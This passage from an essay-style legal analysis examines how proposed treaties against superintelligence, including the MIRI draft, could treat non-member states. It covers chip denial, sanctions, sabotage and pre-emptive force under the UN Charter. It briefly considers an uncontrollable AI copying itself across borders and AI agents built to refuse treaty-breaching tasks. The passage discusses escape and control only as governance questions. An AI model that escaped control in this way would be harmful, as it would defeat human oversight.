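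Article 36 sets a looser rule for rights, because a state needs little protection from being offered one. If the parties intend to give a non-party a right, such as passage through a canal, the law presumes that the non-party agrees unless it indicates otherwise. A state that uses the right must meet any conditions attached to it. For example, the members might offer every state vaccines in a pandemic, on condition that it reports its cases. A holdout could take the vaccines and report its cases, or do neither.

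Under Article 37, changing an obligation that a non-party has accepted normally takes the consent of both sides. The parties may, however, withdraw a right they have given a non-party, unless it is clear that they meant it to be permanent. A holdout that came to rely on the members' vaccines would therefore be wise to get a promise that the supply would continue.

Under Article 38, a rule in a treaty can still come to bind non-parties as customary law.

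These articles protect states but not the other two holdouts. An earlier draft of Article 34 began by stating that a treaty applies only between its parties. The International Law Commission deleted those words, partly to avoid prejudging how treaties apply to individuals. If the valley of the 5,000 lies inside a signatory state, the community cannot use the third-state rule to object to the sensors.

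The members also could not evade the rule by forcing the holdout state to sign. Under Article 52, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. The Convention makes an exception for obligations imposed on an aggressor in conformity with the Charter. The law treats economic pressure differently. Guzman (2012), in *Against Consent*, points out that many forms of pressure people might call coercive remain lawful.

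### Custom and peremptory norms

Customary international law consists of rules that states generally follow because they believe the law requires it. Such rules can begin in a treaty. The Hague Conventions on land warfare bound only their parties at first, but after the Second World War the Nuremberg tribunal held that their rules had become custom. The rules therefore bound non-parties too, as custom rather than as treaty obligations.

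A state can escape a new custom as a persistent objector if it objects openly and consistently before the rule becomes established. Guzman disagrees with some lawyers' conclusion that a state that stayed silent must have agreed. A government may keep quiet because the rule hardly affects it, because it doesn't realise that a custom is forming, or because objecting would be politically awkward. And a new state has to obey customs that formed before it existed. Guzman is right that custom doesn't rest on consent in any ordinary sense, but the exception could still be valuable to a holdout. If the state of 20 million protested from the beginning, it could stay outside an emerging custom that required supervision of superintelligence, an option that a state founded twenty years later would not have.

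Such a custom might also form slowly. If only four countries had enough chips to train a superintelligence, the other countries' abstention would be very little evidence of a custom, because they could not have trained one anyway.

Persistent objection doesn't work against peremptory norms, which states may not set aside even by agreement. Commonly cited examples are the prohibitions on genocide, slavery, torture and the unlawful use of force. The framework's first rule, as applied to states, therefore adds little to what the holdout state already owes everyone. The rule on superintelligence is much harder to fit into this category. Under the Vienna Convention, a peremptory norm must be accepted by the international community of states "as a whole", and there is no agreed procedure for determining whether it has been. Guzman concludes that states can't create new peremptory norms to suit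 the needs of the moment.

### The Security Council as a legislature

Article 2(6) of the UN Charter requires the United Nations to ensure that non-members follow its principles as far as peace and security require. Lawyers have disagreed about whether this binds non-members or only instructs the organisation. When the Security Council ordered sanctions against Rhodesia in 1966, Switzerland, which did not join the UN until 2002, replied that a neutral state could not submit to them. It limited its trade with Rhodesia anyway, so that others could not use Switzerland to evade the sanctions. This arrangement was acceptable to both sides. The legal question stayed open, but it matters much less now that nearly every state is a member.

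The Security Council has far more power over UN members, because they agreed in the Charter to carry out its decisions. These include binding measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace. In April 2004, soon after the exposure of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan's network for selling nuclear technology, the Council used this power to adopt resolution 1540, which bound every state without requiring signature or ratification. States must refrain from helping non-state groups obtain nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, pass and enforce laws against such groups, secure dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports.

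Some states had not joined the existing treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but UN Security Council resolution 1540 imposed overlapping duties on them too. Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, held an elected seat on the Council and voted in favour. It probably helped that the resolution targeted terrorists and smugglers and didn't require any government to give up its own arsenal. A similar resolution on superintelligence might oblige the state of 20 million to stop a private company from training one, without restricting the government's own project.

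It is debatable whether resolution 1540 bound anyone without consent. Each state accepted the Council's powers when it joined the UN, but in 1945 few governments would have expected fifteen states to use those powers to write criminal law for the world. The Charter also has no clause allowing members to withdraw. The community of 5,000 would have a similar complaint about future amendments if the framework's members made it join.

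The veto makes this kind of lawmaking very uneven. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can block it. Guzman cites a count of 477 Chapter VII resolutions since 1946, of which only 21 date from the Cold War. Almost all concerned particular conflicts, and with few exceptions they targeted small, weak or unpopular states. The Council probably could not act against a holdout state allied with a permanent member, even if the holdout's data centres were very dangerous.

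### Antarctica

Some treaties seem to create a status that everyone must respect, which lawyers call an objective regime. The usual examples are treaties that neutralise or demilitarise a territory, or open an international river to all shipping. The twelve original parties to the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 agreed to keep the continent free of military activity and to put territorial claims on hold. They also promised to make appropriate efforts, consistent with the UN Charter, to see that nobody else acted against the treaty's principles there.

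Some members of the International Law Commission wanted a separate article on objective regimes, meaning treaty arrangements that can come to bind all states, and cited Antarctica. Others agreed that such arrangements exist but thought that customary law and the rule on rights for non-parties already explained them. The Commission left the category out because states were unlikely to accept that a treaty could create such a regime directly, and it considered that the existing routes went "as far as is at present possible". *Treaties Establishing Objective Regimes*, a chapter on the Vienna Convention, argues that the Commission neglected a real category, because these treaties can affect non-parties even when their rules are not customary law.

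Antarctica is a weak precedent for founders who might want to call a worldwide framework an objective regime, meaning one that binds even states that have not joined. It has no native population, so banning military bases there did not change how anyone's own country was run. Malaysia still campaigned in the UN during the 1980s against what it saw as control of a continent by a small club, before joining the treaty in 2011. Supervising data centres inside a state that has refused supervision would be much more intrusive, and Malaysia's objection would be stronger there.

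### Disadvantages without obligations

A treaty can harm states that it doesn't bind. Guzman gives the example of OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation. Its members' agreements make most other countries pay more for oil, though those countries never consented and have no duty towards OPEC. A treaty's members can create such disadvantages deliberately, to protect the treaty or to make staying out less attractive.

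The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts trade with non-parties to protect the ozone layer. Its members had to stop importing the main ozone-destroying chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They later restricted imports of products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators. Without these limits, factories could have moved to countries outside the agreement and sold their output back to the members.

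The protocol also contains an exception that would suit the community of 5,000. Members may trade with a non-party if their meeting finds that it fully complies with the controls and has submitted data to show this. A state can therefore avoid the penalty without joining. The community would still have to find a form of checking that its faith allowed.

By 2009 every UN member had joined the protocol, but it is hard to say how much the trade limits contributed. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries pay for substitutes. Developing countries also had extra time to comply, and substitutes were becoming easier to get. South Korea, which joined in 1992, exported the kinds of goods the limits would have affected, so the threat to its trade is a more likely explanation there. The dates fit both explanations, and nobody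 can observe what would have happened without the trade limits.

Trade limits are likely to put more pressure on outsiders as a treaty gains members. If members that bought a fifth of an outsider's refrigerators stop buying them, it can sell them elsewhere, but if they bought nine tenths, it has almost no market left. The pressure is therefore greatest on the last few holdouts, whose absence may matter least. That would be an advantage for something like superintelligence, where a single holdout could endanger everybody. But trade limits would not affect an individual who trades with nobody.

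The 1995 Fish Stocks Agreement deals with fish that cross between national waters and the high seas. Under Article 8, a state gets access to a fishery managed by a regional organisation only if it joins the organisation or, as Montreal also allows, agrees to follow the rules without joining, in this case the organisation's conservation measures. The article binds only parties to the agreement, but they may take deterrent measures against vessels from non-parties if those measures are consistent with international law.

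The agreement followed a dispute over turbot off Newfoundland. Spain and Portugal had refused a regional quota, and in March 1995 Canada seized a Spanish ship, the *Estai*, 245 nautical miles from the coast. Canada may have been right about the turbot, but it had also made sure that the International Court of Justice could not review its conduct. According to Guzman, Canada had changed its acceptance of the court's jurisdiction to exclude such disputes two days before it adopted the law authorising seizures.

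The International Criminal Court can try citizens of countries that never joined it for genocide, war crimes or crimes against humanity committed on a member's territory. Supporters argue that this imposes no obligation on those countries, because any state may try foreigners for crimes committed on its soil, and a member merely lets an international court do so instead. The United States has objected strongly and imposed sanctions on court officials.

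The supporters' argument works well for an ordinary soldier who commits murder abroad. It is less convincing when the accused is an official carrying out government policy, because judging him comes close to judging his state. The court's member states seem to have recognized some of this difficulty when they dealt with the crime of aggression, which leaders commit through their states. They excluded nationals of non-parties from the court's jurisdiction over that crime unless the Security Council refers the case.

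A treaty court can also have jurisdiction over conduct inside a non-party when the harm crosses into a member state. In 2018 the International Criminal Court ruled that it could consider the alleged deportation of Rohingya people from Myanmar, a non-party, because they had ended up in Bangladesh, a member. Members of the framework might apply the same reasoning if a pathogen escaped from a holdout's laboratory and killed people in a member state. This would let them prosecute those responsible after the escape, but not inspect the laboratory beforehand.

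### When the old arrangement disappears

States sometimes obtain others' consent to a new rule by making the old one impossible to maintain. Iceland claimed exclusive fishing rights up to 12 miles from its coast, then extended the claim to 50 miles in 1972. The International Court of Justice ruled for Britain in 1974, but Iceland extended its claim to 200 miles the next year. By 1982, 55 states claimed 200-mile economic zones, and even strong opponents such as the United States, Japan and the Soviet Union could no longer protect the old freedom to fish by withholding consent. They negotiated a compromise in which coastal states controlled fishing in the zones and other countries kept their navigation rights.

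Something similar happened in trade. Developing countries had resisted stronger patent and copyright rules for years. In the 1990s richer countries included those rules in the agreements that created the World Trade Organization. Because the new organization replaced the old trading system, a country had to accept the whole package or lose its place in world trade. Guzman compares this method to a thief demanding your money or your life, but notes that developing countries may have gained enough from better market access to make the bargain worthwhile.

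Countries that accepted the package are legally bound by it, but morally their acceptance is weaker evidence of agreement, for the reason Simmons gives about consent that isn't free. The Montreal limits seem easier to defend, because they concerned the dangerous chemicals themselves and a non-party could avoid the limits by controlling those chemicals. If the framework's founders shut holdouts out of all trade, including food and medicine, they would be following the World Trade Organization's example and going well beyond it.

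### Outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. Its members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and the five states it recognises as nuclear powers promise not to help others get them. Guzman thinks the treaty may have greatly reduced the number of nuclear-armed states. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. India and Pakistan have tested nuclear weapons, and Israel neither confirms nor denies having any.

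India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and other countries have treated them very differently. After India's first test in 1974, exporting countries formed a group to restrict sales of nuclear technology. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after both held tests in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted Pakistan's help in Afghanistan. In 2008 the exporters' group let India buy civilian nuclear technology without joining the treaty or giving up its weapons. Pakistan received no such exemption. Israel has faced little comparable punishment and has kept strong American support. None of the three had broken the treaty, since it did not bind them. Their treatment depended heavily on how much other countries wanted their friendship.

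North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. It announced its withdrawal in 1993, then suspended it one day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced its withdrawal again and claimed it needed to give only one more day's notice. The treaty requires three months' notice and an explanation of the extraordinary events that justify leaving. Its members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

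After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council ordered it to give up its weapons and follow the obligations of the treaty's members. North Korea had tried to leave the treaty, but the Council now imposed much the same duties on it, along with sanctions that India, Israel and Pakistan never faced from the Council. North Korea kept its weapons and had carried out six tests by 2017.

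Part of the contrast with Montreal is that a country outside the ozone agreement kept only a few cheap chemicals, while a country that builds nuclear weapons may believe that they guarantee its survival. Guzman observes that the states outside the nuclear treaty are not a random selection, and that the threat of losing some benefits was too weak to bring them in. The state of 20 million might value a superintelligence as much as others have valued the bomb, in which case a trade ban like Montreal's would probably fail.

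A treaty can also provide that it takes effect only if every state joins. No state could then benefit without joining, so states that wanted the treaty would have to sign. But a single state that preferred no treaty could block it. If the Non-Proliferation Treaty had required India, Pakistan and Israel to join, it might never have taken effect.

### Should states keep their veto?

Guzman thinks international law gives consent too much weight. Suppose the state of 20 million would lose $200 billion by accepting supervision, while everyone else would gain safety worth $1 trillion. The world would be $800 billion better off, but the state would refuse unless the others paid it at least $200 billion. A single rich neighbour might easily arrange the payment. If 150 governments had to share it, each would prefer the others to pay, and the state could hold out like the last landowner in the reservoir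 case. A change is a Pareto improvement if it makes somebody better off and nobody worse off. It is a Kaldor-Hicks improvement if the winners gain more than the losers lose, whether or not the winners compensate them. A consent rule blocks every Kaldor-Hicks improvement that the winners can't turn into a Pareto improvement by paying the losers.

He considers three reasons for requiring consent and finds each too weak to justify giving every state a veto. States more readily obey rules they have accepted, but they also break many of those. Consent can make a rule legitimate, but most people would call a parliament that required unanimity undemocratic. Although requiring consent protects states from harmful rules, it also blocks many good ones.

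His proposal is much milder than his title suggests. He considers a world legislature utopian and wants states to remain the main political units. He argues that international organisations should issue more recommendations without waiting for every member to agree, and that other countries should press reluctant states to follow them. His proposal would not justify forcing a non-party to join.

Krisch (2014), in *The Decay of Consent*, examined what states do about business monopolies, climate change and terrorist financing. He found that international law in these areas has remained largely consensual, but that governments increasingly bypass it through informal bodies and unilateral action, where consent matters less and hierarchy is often marked. Benvenisti and Downs, in *Comment on Nico Krisch*, count him among the scholars who worry about this trend. Krisch has some sympathy with the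 case for weaker consent, but finds it one-sided because it leaves out who should decide a given matter.

His findings support the case for requiring consent. A small state might do well to give up its veto to a fair world parliament, but if the realistic alternative is a few powerful governments deciding among themselves, consent may be its only formal protection. The French jurist Prosper Weil warned in 1983 that a handful of states could claim to speak for the whole international community and impose their preferences as higher law. Krisch also cites the political scientist Fritz Scharpf, who originally held that good results alone could justify only measures that leave nobody worse off. On that view, the $800 billion gain would not justify overriding the holdout unless the winners compensated it for its loss. Scharpf later relaxed this limit, especially for law made by European judges.

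An Enforcer could make states obey rules they had rejected. Guzman's first reason for consent, that it encourages obedience, would then disappear, and members would have less practical need for a holdout's consent. But Guzman's confidence in international organisations rests partly on states' ability to ignore them or leave, which limits the harm a bad decision can do. No state could ignore an Enforcer, so a holdout would have more reason to insist that its consent be required.

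### Whose consent is it?

Guzman concedes that a government's agreement does not necessarily show that a treaty is good for its people, since the government may not represent them. He calls this a serious problem but thinks the international system has to accept governments as their people's representatives unless it is willing to investigate how they work internally.

South Africa's apartheid government stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and secretly built nuclear weapons without the consent of the Black majority, who could not vote. It dismantled the weapons and joined the treaty in 1991, when the majority still could not vote. If the government did not represent South Africans when it refused to join, it is hard to see how it represented them when it joined.

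The framework's members would face the same difficulty if they dismissed the holdout government as unrepresentative. Some of their own governments would probably be dictatorships, and the same test would invalidate those governments' signatures too. The members could reply that joining protects people from a catastrophe while refusing exposes them to one. That may be true, but it is an argument about what is good for the 20 million people, and it would apply equally if no government had signed on anyone's behalf.

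A free referendum would be better evidence than a cabinet decision. If 12 million voted to stay out and 8 million to join, the government could fairly claim to speak for the country, though not for each person in it. The members could still offer to admit any of the 8 million who wanted to move. The holdout government would have to let them leave, but it would not have to accept the framework.

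## How proposed treaties on superintelligence treat non-members

A treaty usually binds only its members. This is a problem for a treaty against superintelligence, because a single non-member could build what the members have promised not to. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has drafted a treaty that tries to deal with non-members too.

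### The MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a treaty of fifteen articles, with commentary. The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP), the arithmetic steps a computer performs. DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took about four times that many. Smaller runs above 10²² FLOP would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors.

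Under Article I, members must "assist, or not impede, reasonable measures" against development in non-party states. This does not oblige them to enforce the ban against outsiders themselves, as MIRI's *Summary* explains, so a member could fulfil the duty by doing nothing.

Under Article XII, members also promise not to answer a measured attack on a forbidden project with reprisals or sanctions. This promise may deprive a holdout of its allies, even though the agreement gives the holdout no new duties. Suppose a neighbour has promised to defend the state of 20 million and then joins the coalition. If another member bombs the state's data centres in such an attack, the neighbour can't keep both promises.

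The versions of the treaty use mostly the same article numbers but govern the coalition differently. In the 2025 report, an Executive Council consisting at first of the United States and China decides everything by consensus and can amend the agreement for every member without asking the others. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an undated version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a council of fifteen instead, with five seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten for elected members. Every member state also has a vote in a yearly conference. For the restrictions on non-parties, Article I cites Articles V and VII in the report, and V, VI and VII on the website. The website's list is better because the report's own ban on sales is in Article VI. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published a sixteen-page version in conference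 proceedings under the same title as the report.

A government might reasonably refuse to sign a treaty that two foreign powers can rewrite but be willing to join one that gives every member a vote. Refusing the first treaty would then be only weak evidence that the government wants to build a superintelligence.

### Chips, sanctions and surveillance

The measures against a non-party fall into three groups. Members can withhold things they own, try to contain what the non-party does with its own resources, or use force.

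| Kind of measure | What members may do | Effect on the state of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Denial of benefits | Refuse to sell it AI chips and the equipment for making them | Its data centres wear out without replacements |
| Containment | Spy on its AI projects, block smuggling, freeze assets, and impose sanctions and visa bans | It can still train AI on the chips it has, at a rising cost |
| Force | Sabotage its computers, seize its chips or destroy its data centres | It loses the means to train AI |

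Article I reserves dangerous AI hardware for members and denies it to non-parties, citing the safety of "all life on Earth". The treaty can't forbid a non-party from keeping the chips it already has, but it can stop members from selling it more. Article VI sets a presumption of denial for requests to sell AI chips to non-parties. AI chips usually last only a few years, so a non-party that couldn't make its own would gradually lose computing capacity.

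The sales restrictions also cover products that have little to do with superintelligence, such as the processors in modern phones, because members need permission to sell a non-party any chip made with 28-nanometre technology or better. The coalition might routinely approve such sales. If it did not, the shortage would affect all 20 million people, including the 8 million who would like to join.

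Scher and colleagues describe access to chips as both an incentive to become a member and a precaution. Withholding chips can serve the first aim while doing little for the second. Suppose a non-party offered to let inspectors watch every large cluster of chips but refused to accept the council's amendments. Selling it chips would then be about as safe as selling them to a member, and refusing would mainly punish it for staying out. The commentary's discussion of Taiwan suggests a solution. Taiwan has not joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors. The coalition could offer any non-party similar terms. This would not help the state of 20 million, whose government objects to the inspectors themselves.

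The first step in containing non-party countries is to detect dangerous AI work there. Article X encourages members to help with this but does not require it. The largest data centres can be found through their power use. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate centres with about 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, are unsure about those with 1,000, and expect clusters of fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Members would therefore know about a holdout's main project but might miss a smaller one.

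Sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council normally come next. MIRI lists them alongside sabotage and air strikes as examples of what Article XII authorises. In the full text, however, they are steps to try first, and "Protective Actions" refers only to the sabotage, seizure and military action that may follow. Members' promise not to retaliate therefore covers Protective Actions but not sanctions.

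### The price of leaving

A member may leave if extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests, but it must give twelve months' notice. During that year, it must help the other members ensure that it can't build dangerous AI after leaving. It must send its chip-making equipment and any chip clusters larger than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to places the Executive Council approves, or make them permanently unusable. Article XV includes no payment for any of this. Once the state is a non-party, members may still attack it if they find credible evidence that it is trying to build a superintelligence.

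A state that joins and then leaves ends up worse off than one that never joined, because the non-member keeps its data centres and faces the same threat of attack. This gives a government that is unsure about the agreement a good reason not to try it. The rule might therefore create some of the holdouts that the coalition fears most.

A good argument for such a rule is that, without it, a state could join, buy chips and factories that members sell only to one another, and then leave with everything it needs. The argument is strongest for hardware the state acquired as a member. For hardware it owned before joining, members could offer to buy the chips at a fair price or leave them in place under seal. Either option would make joining less risky, although inspectors would have to keep visiting a country that had just left.

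### Force and the UN Charter

Under Article XII, a single member may use force without first asking the Executive Council if it has credible evidence that another state is trying to develop superintelligence or is about to start. The force must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort, and the attacker may not use it to take territory or change the government. The attacker must publish its reasons and the conditions for stopping. The Council reviews the attack later, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could probably block a finding against itself. A non-member whose data centre was destroyed could not use the dispute procedure, because only members can raise a complaint.

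Evidence that a holdout has exceeded the training limits might also be weaker than it sounds. Article II treats any unauthorised training above the limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would need about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. At the same efficiency, a data centre with 100,000 of them would need less than three hours. Companies had already trained between 50 and 100 models beyond that limit by mid-2025, without disaster, so crossing it would not show that the holdout was about to produce something uncontrollable. The limit is low because nobody knows where the danger begins, and because better methods cut the computation needed for a given ability by about a factor of three each year. At that rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in three years' time would achieve as much as a run 27 times larger with current methods.

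The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other. The two main exceptions are Security Council authorisation and self-defence under Article 51, which applies "if an armed attack occurs". Scher and colleagues rely on Article 51 and argue that the speed and scale of the threat may require states to act pre-emptively.

Lawyers disagree about how early a state may use force in self-defence. On the strictest reading, it must wait for an attack to start. Many lawyers also accept force against an attack that is about to happen. They often cite the *Caroline* affair of 1837, when British forces destroyed an American steamer that was supplying rebels in Canada. The American Secretary of State, Daniel Webster, later told Britain that it had to show a danger so immediate that it left no other means and no time to deliberate. Preventive force against a threat that is still developing has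 much less support. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981.

By this standard, bombing the holdout's data centres during training would usually count as preventive. Members could reply that a danger should count as imminent when they have their last chance to stop it, because destroying the original data centre would not stop an uncontrollable AI that had already copied itself to other countries. This is a serious reply, and it resembles Nozick's reason for allowing people to stop a danger that can cause harm without any further wrong decision. But there is a last chance to stop even a very unlikely danger. If the training run had a one in a million chance of producing an uncontrollable AI, members would still have only a limited time to bomb it. They therefore need good evidence that the danger is probable enough, as well as evidence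 that time is short.

Self-defence is also a poor justification because an AI that escapes by accident is not an attack by the state that built it. A separate plea of necessity can excuse a state that breaks an obligation in order to avert a grave and imminent peril. However, the International Law Commission's rules on state responsibility do not allow this plea for breaches of peremptory norms, such as the ban on aggression. A state that bombed data centres might therefore have no recognised defence, even if its fears were correct.

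The members can't make such attacks lawful by agreeing among themselves, because Article 103 of the UN Charter says a state's Charter obligations prevail over its obligations under other treaties. Members would have a somewhat better case against a fellow member that cheated, because it had accepted Article XII in advance. The state of 20 million had not accepted it, and a state that had withdrawn could argue that its acceptance ended when it left.

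Sabotage by computer is harder to classify. Many governments judge a cyber operation by its effects, so malware that made the cooling system destroy the chips would look much more like force than malware that paused the training. The commentary cites Stuxnet, the program that wrecked Iranian uranium centrifuges in 2010, and the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. These attacks are good evidence that powerful states will act against projects they fear, but they do not show that the attacks were lawful.

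The Security Council offers a firmer legal basis, because it can authorise force against a threat to peace before anyone has attacked. With the United States and China leading the coalition, two of the five vetoes might no longer be an obstacle. But in the draft, appealing to the Council is only one of the steps to try before using force. If the Council refused, a member could still attack under Article XII, but it would be breaking the Charter unless it could prove self-defence.

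### Trade pressure and shared fear

In *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Alex Amadori and colleagues consider what less powerful countries could do if neither the United States nor China would join a treaty at first. Their proposed coalition would restrict trade with non-members and impose heavier penalties on states that kept pursuing superintelligence, so that joining became more attractive as the coalition grew.

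This plan depends less on the cooperation of two governments, and it does not leave them in charge of everyone else's rules. It is also harder to carry out, because a group of middle powers could put great pressure on a country of 20 million but much less on a superpower. Trade limits also affect people who have nothing to do with AI. If a poor country with no data centres refuses to sign because it dislikes foreign inspectors, a chip ban would do it little harm, but a general trade penalty might ruin its farmers even though the country endangers nobody. The pressure would be much easier to defend if the plan included an exception like the Montreal Protocol's for countries that comply without joining.

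Others think states may need little enforcement. Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that anyone who thinks superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage should fear racing to build it. Rivals would have a reason to attack before the project was finished. The state building the AI might lose control of it, and even if it kept control, the few people in charge of the AI could take over the state.

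They model the choice as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Suppose both states get 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Read in the usual order, the table in *The Manhattan Trap* has these last two numbers the other way round, which would make holding back the best choice whatever the other state did.) If a state thinks the other will hold back with probability *p*, it expects 10*p* from holding back and 2*p* + (1 − *p*) from racing. Holding back is better when

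10*p* > 1 + *p*,

that is, when *p* is greater than one in nine. A state could therefore choose restraint even if it had quite serious doubts about its rival. This supports the claim that verification need not be perfect.

The argument works well for states that share the fear, but a holdout may not. Suppose the government of the 20 million is confident that it can control its AI, and values being the only state to have one at 12 instead of 2. It then does better by racing whatever the others do, and more trust will not change its mind. The model also has only two players. If ten states could each build a superintelligence, and each had a 95 per cent chance of holding back, the chance that all ten would hold back is about 60 per cent. That might satisfy someone deciding whether to race, but not MIRI, which thinks a single failure could kill everyone.

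Katzke and Futerman also rely on the threat of force. They suggest that the prospect of a war between great powers "may be enforcement enough". A holdout would therefore face much the same threat as under the MIRI draft, but without that draft's rules about civilians, territory and when to stop. If states are likely to attack superintelligence projects anyway, writing those rules down has some merit. But a treaty that describes how to attack could also make it easier for states to do so.

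### When governments do the enforcing

All these proposals depend on governments to enforce them. The MIRI draft has a technical body with inspectors but no army, and relies heavily on the members' own intelligence agencies. This dependence on governments makes enforcement uneven. Members would hesitate to bomb a nuclear-armed holdout, and a holdout with a powerful ally outside the coalition might be safe too. A country of 20 million with neither nuclear weapons nor such an ally would be the easiest to attack, even if its project was less dangerous than another country's.

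Weak enforcement also gives a holdout some protection that it would lose under an Enforcer nobody can resist. Governments have to persuade their parliaments, pay for the operation and worry about retaliation, so they are less likely to attack on suspicion alone. An Enforcer might treat similar holdouts alike, but it would not have these reasons to hesitate.

AI could change enforcement before anything like an Enforcer exists. *Treaty-Following AI*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes that states build AI agents that follow instructions unless an instruction would breach a particular treaty. An agent is an AI that carries out long tasks by itself. If a general in a member state told such an agent to hide a forbidden training run, it would refuse. Other states would then have less need to inspect everything the general did, as long as they could check that his agents were built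 this way. The article covers states' agents and leaves private companies' agents for later.

By default, a non-party's AI agents would not follow a treaty it had rejected, though they might follow others it had joined. The scheme would then help the coalition least where it was most worried.

But a non-party might buy its agents abroad. Suppose the state of 20 million gets most of them from companies in member countries, and those companies make every agent follow the MIRI agreement. If the finance ministry asked its agents to plan the budget for an unsupervised training run, they would refuse. The state's own staff would in effect be obeying an agreement that the state has no legal duty to obey. If the coalition lowered the training limit, the agents would refuse more tasks. Under Article III, the head of the technical body can make such a change immediately, for up to thirty days, when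 delay would be a security risk.

Selling a non-member state AI agents that follow the treaty is milder than an air strike, and sellers don't usually have to help with a project they think is dangerous. The practice is easiest to defend if the sellers tell the state which treaty the agents follow, and if the agents refuse openly instead of secretly reporting its ministry. The state also needs a real alternative. It could run older models that anyone can download, but training a competitive model might take more than 10²⁴ FLOP, which the members would treat as an attempt to build superintelligence. As models improved, the state might have to choose between agents that obey a treaty it hasn't joined and agents that are years out of date.

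Non-parties could also benefit. If members' military agents had to follow Article XII, they would refuse to help with an attack meant to seize territory. If they also had to follow the UN Charter, they would need to decide whether preventive force is ever lawful, which human lawyers have not settled. *Treaty-Following AI* considers letting agents apply the ordinary rules for interpreting treaties, or giving each treaty its own interpretive rules and tribunal. It would matter a good deal to non-parties whether they could bring cases to that tribunal. Even if agents refused to plan an unlawful attack, human officers could still plan it themselves.

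### What governments have agreed by late 2026

No government has adopted anything like the MIRI draft. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and does not limit the size of training runs.

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed to set up a direct channel for warning each other about serious incidents. MIRI's plan for reaching its agreement in stages includes similar channels, but only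 as an early step, well before any limits on training.

The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Xi called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Trump told the other leaders at the summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). It is hard to see how he could lead a coalition that sets worldwide training limits while holding that position.

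The two countries, which would have to deny chips to everyone else, also have not settled what chips they will sell each other. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes new friction over American restrictions on advanced AI chips. Xi has proposed a shared cloud platform and an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies. If China provided these services widely, the state of 20 million might be able to rent computing power that American companies refused to sell it.

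## Quarantine and the least restrictive means

A coalition that refuses to sell chips to a holdout state is putting it in a kind of quarantine, much as governments have long done with people who might carry a disease. Lawyers and doctors still disagree about when quarantine is fair, but most accept the rule of least restrictive means, which permits a restriction only if no milder one would achieve the aim.

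### The test in human rights law

The UN Economic and Social Council's *Siracusa Principles on the Limitation and Derogation Provisions* (1985) set out the rule in detail. They interpret the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that protects freedoms such as movement, privacy and religion but lets states limit many of them for public health or safety. Thirty-one experts in international law met in Siracusa, Italy, in 1984 to write them, according to the AAICJ's *Siracusa Principles*, an edition from the American jurists' association that organised the drafting. The principles are not binding by themselves, but they are a careful statement of what the treaty requires.

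Members who wanted to restrict the community of 5,000 would have to show five things:

1. They are acting under a clear, published law, and for a legitimate aim such as preventing a plague. Pushing the community into joining would not count.
2. Objective evidence shows a pressing need.
3. No milder measure would be enough.
4. The restriction is proportionate to the aim.
5. The community can challenge the restriction and get a remedy if the members have abused it.

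The burden of proof lies with whoever imposes the restriction, so the community would not have to prove itself harmless.

Stricter rules apply when a state suspends rights in an emergency than when it limits them. The danger must be actual or imminent, and "apprehension of potential danger" is not enough. The legislature must review the measures promptly and at regular intervals, and the state may not detain anybody indefinitely. Ordinary limits have no fixed expiry date, but they stop being necessary once the danger passes or somebody invents a milder alternative.

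Even in an emergency, a state may not suspend freedom of thought, conscience and religion, but the Covenant lets it limit how people practise a religion when public safety requires it. A sensor restricts the community's practice without changing what it believes, so the ban on suspension does not by itself rule out monitoring. The community's better argument is that a limit may not destroy the essence of a right. If living unobserved is the centre of its faith, permanent monitoring might leave very little of that faith to practise.

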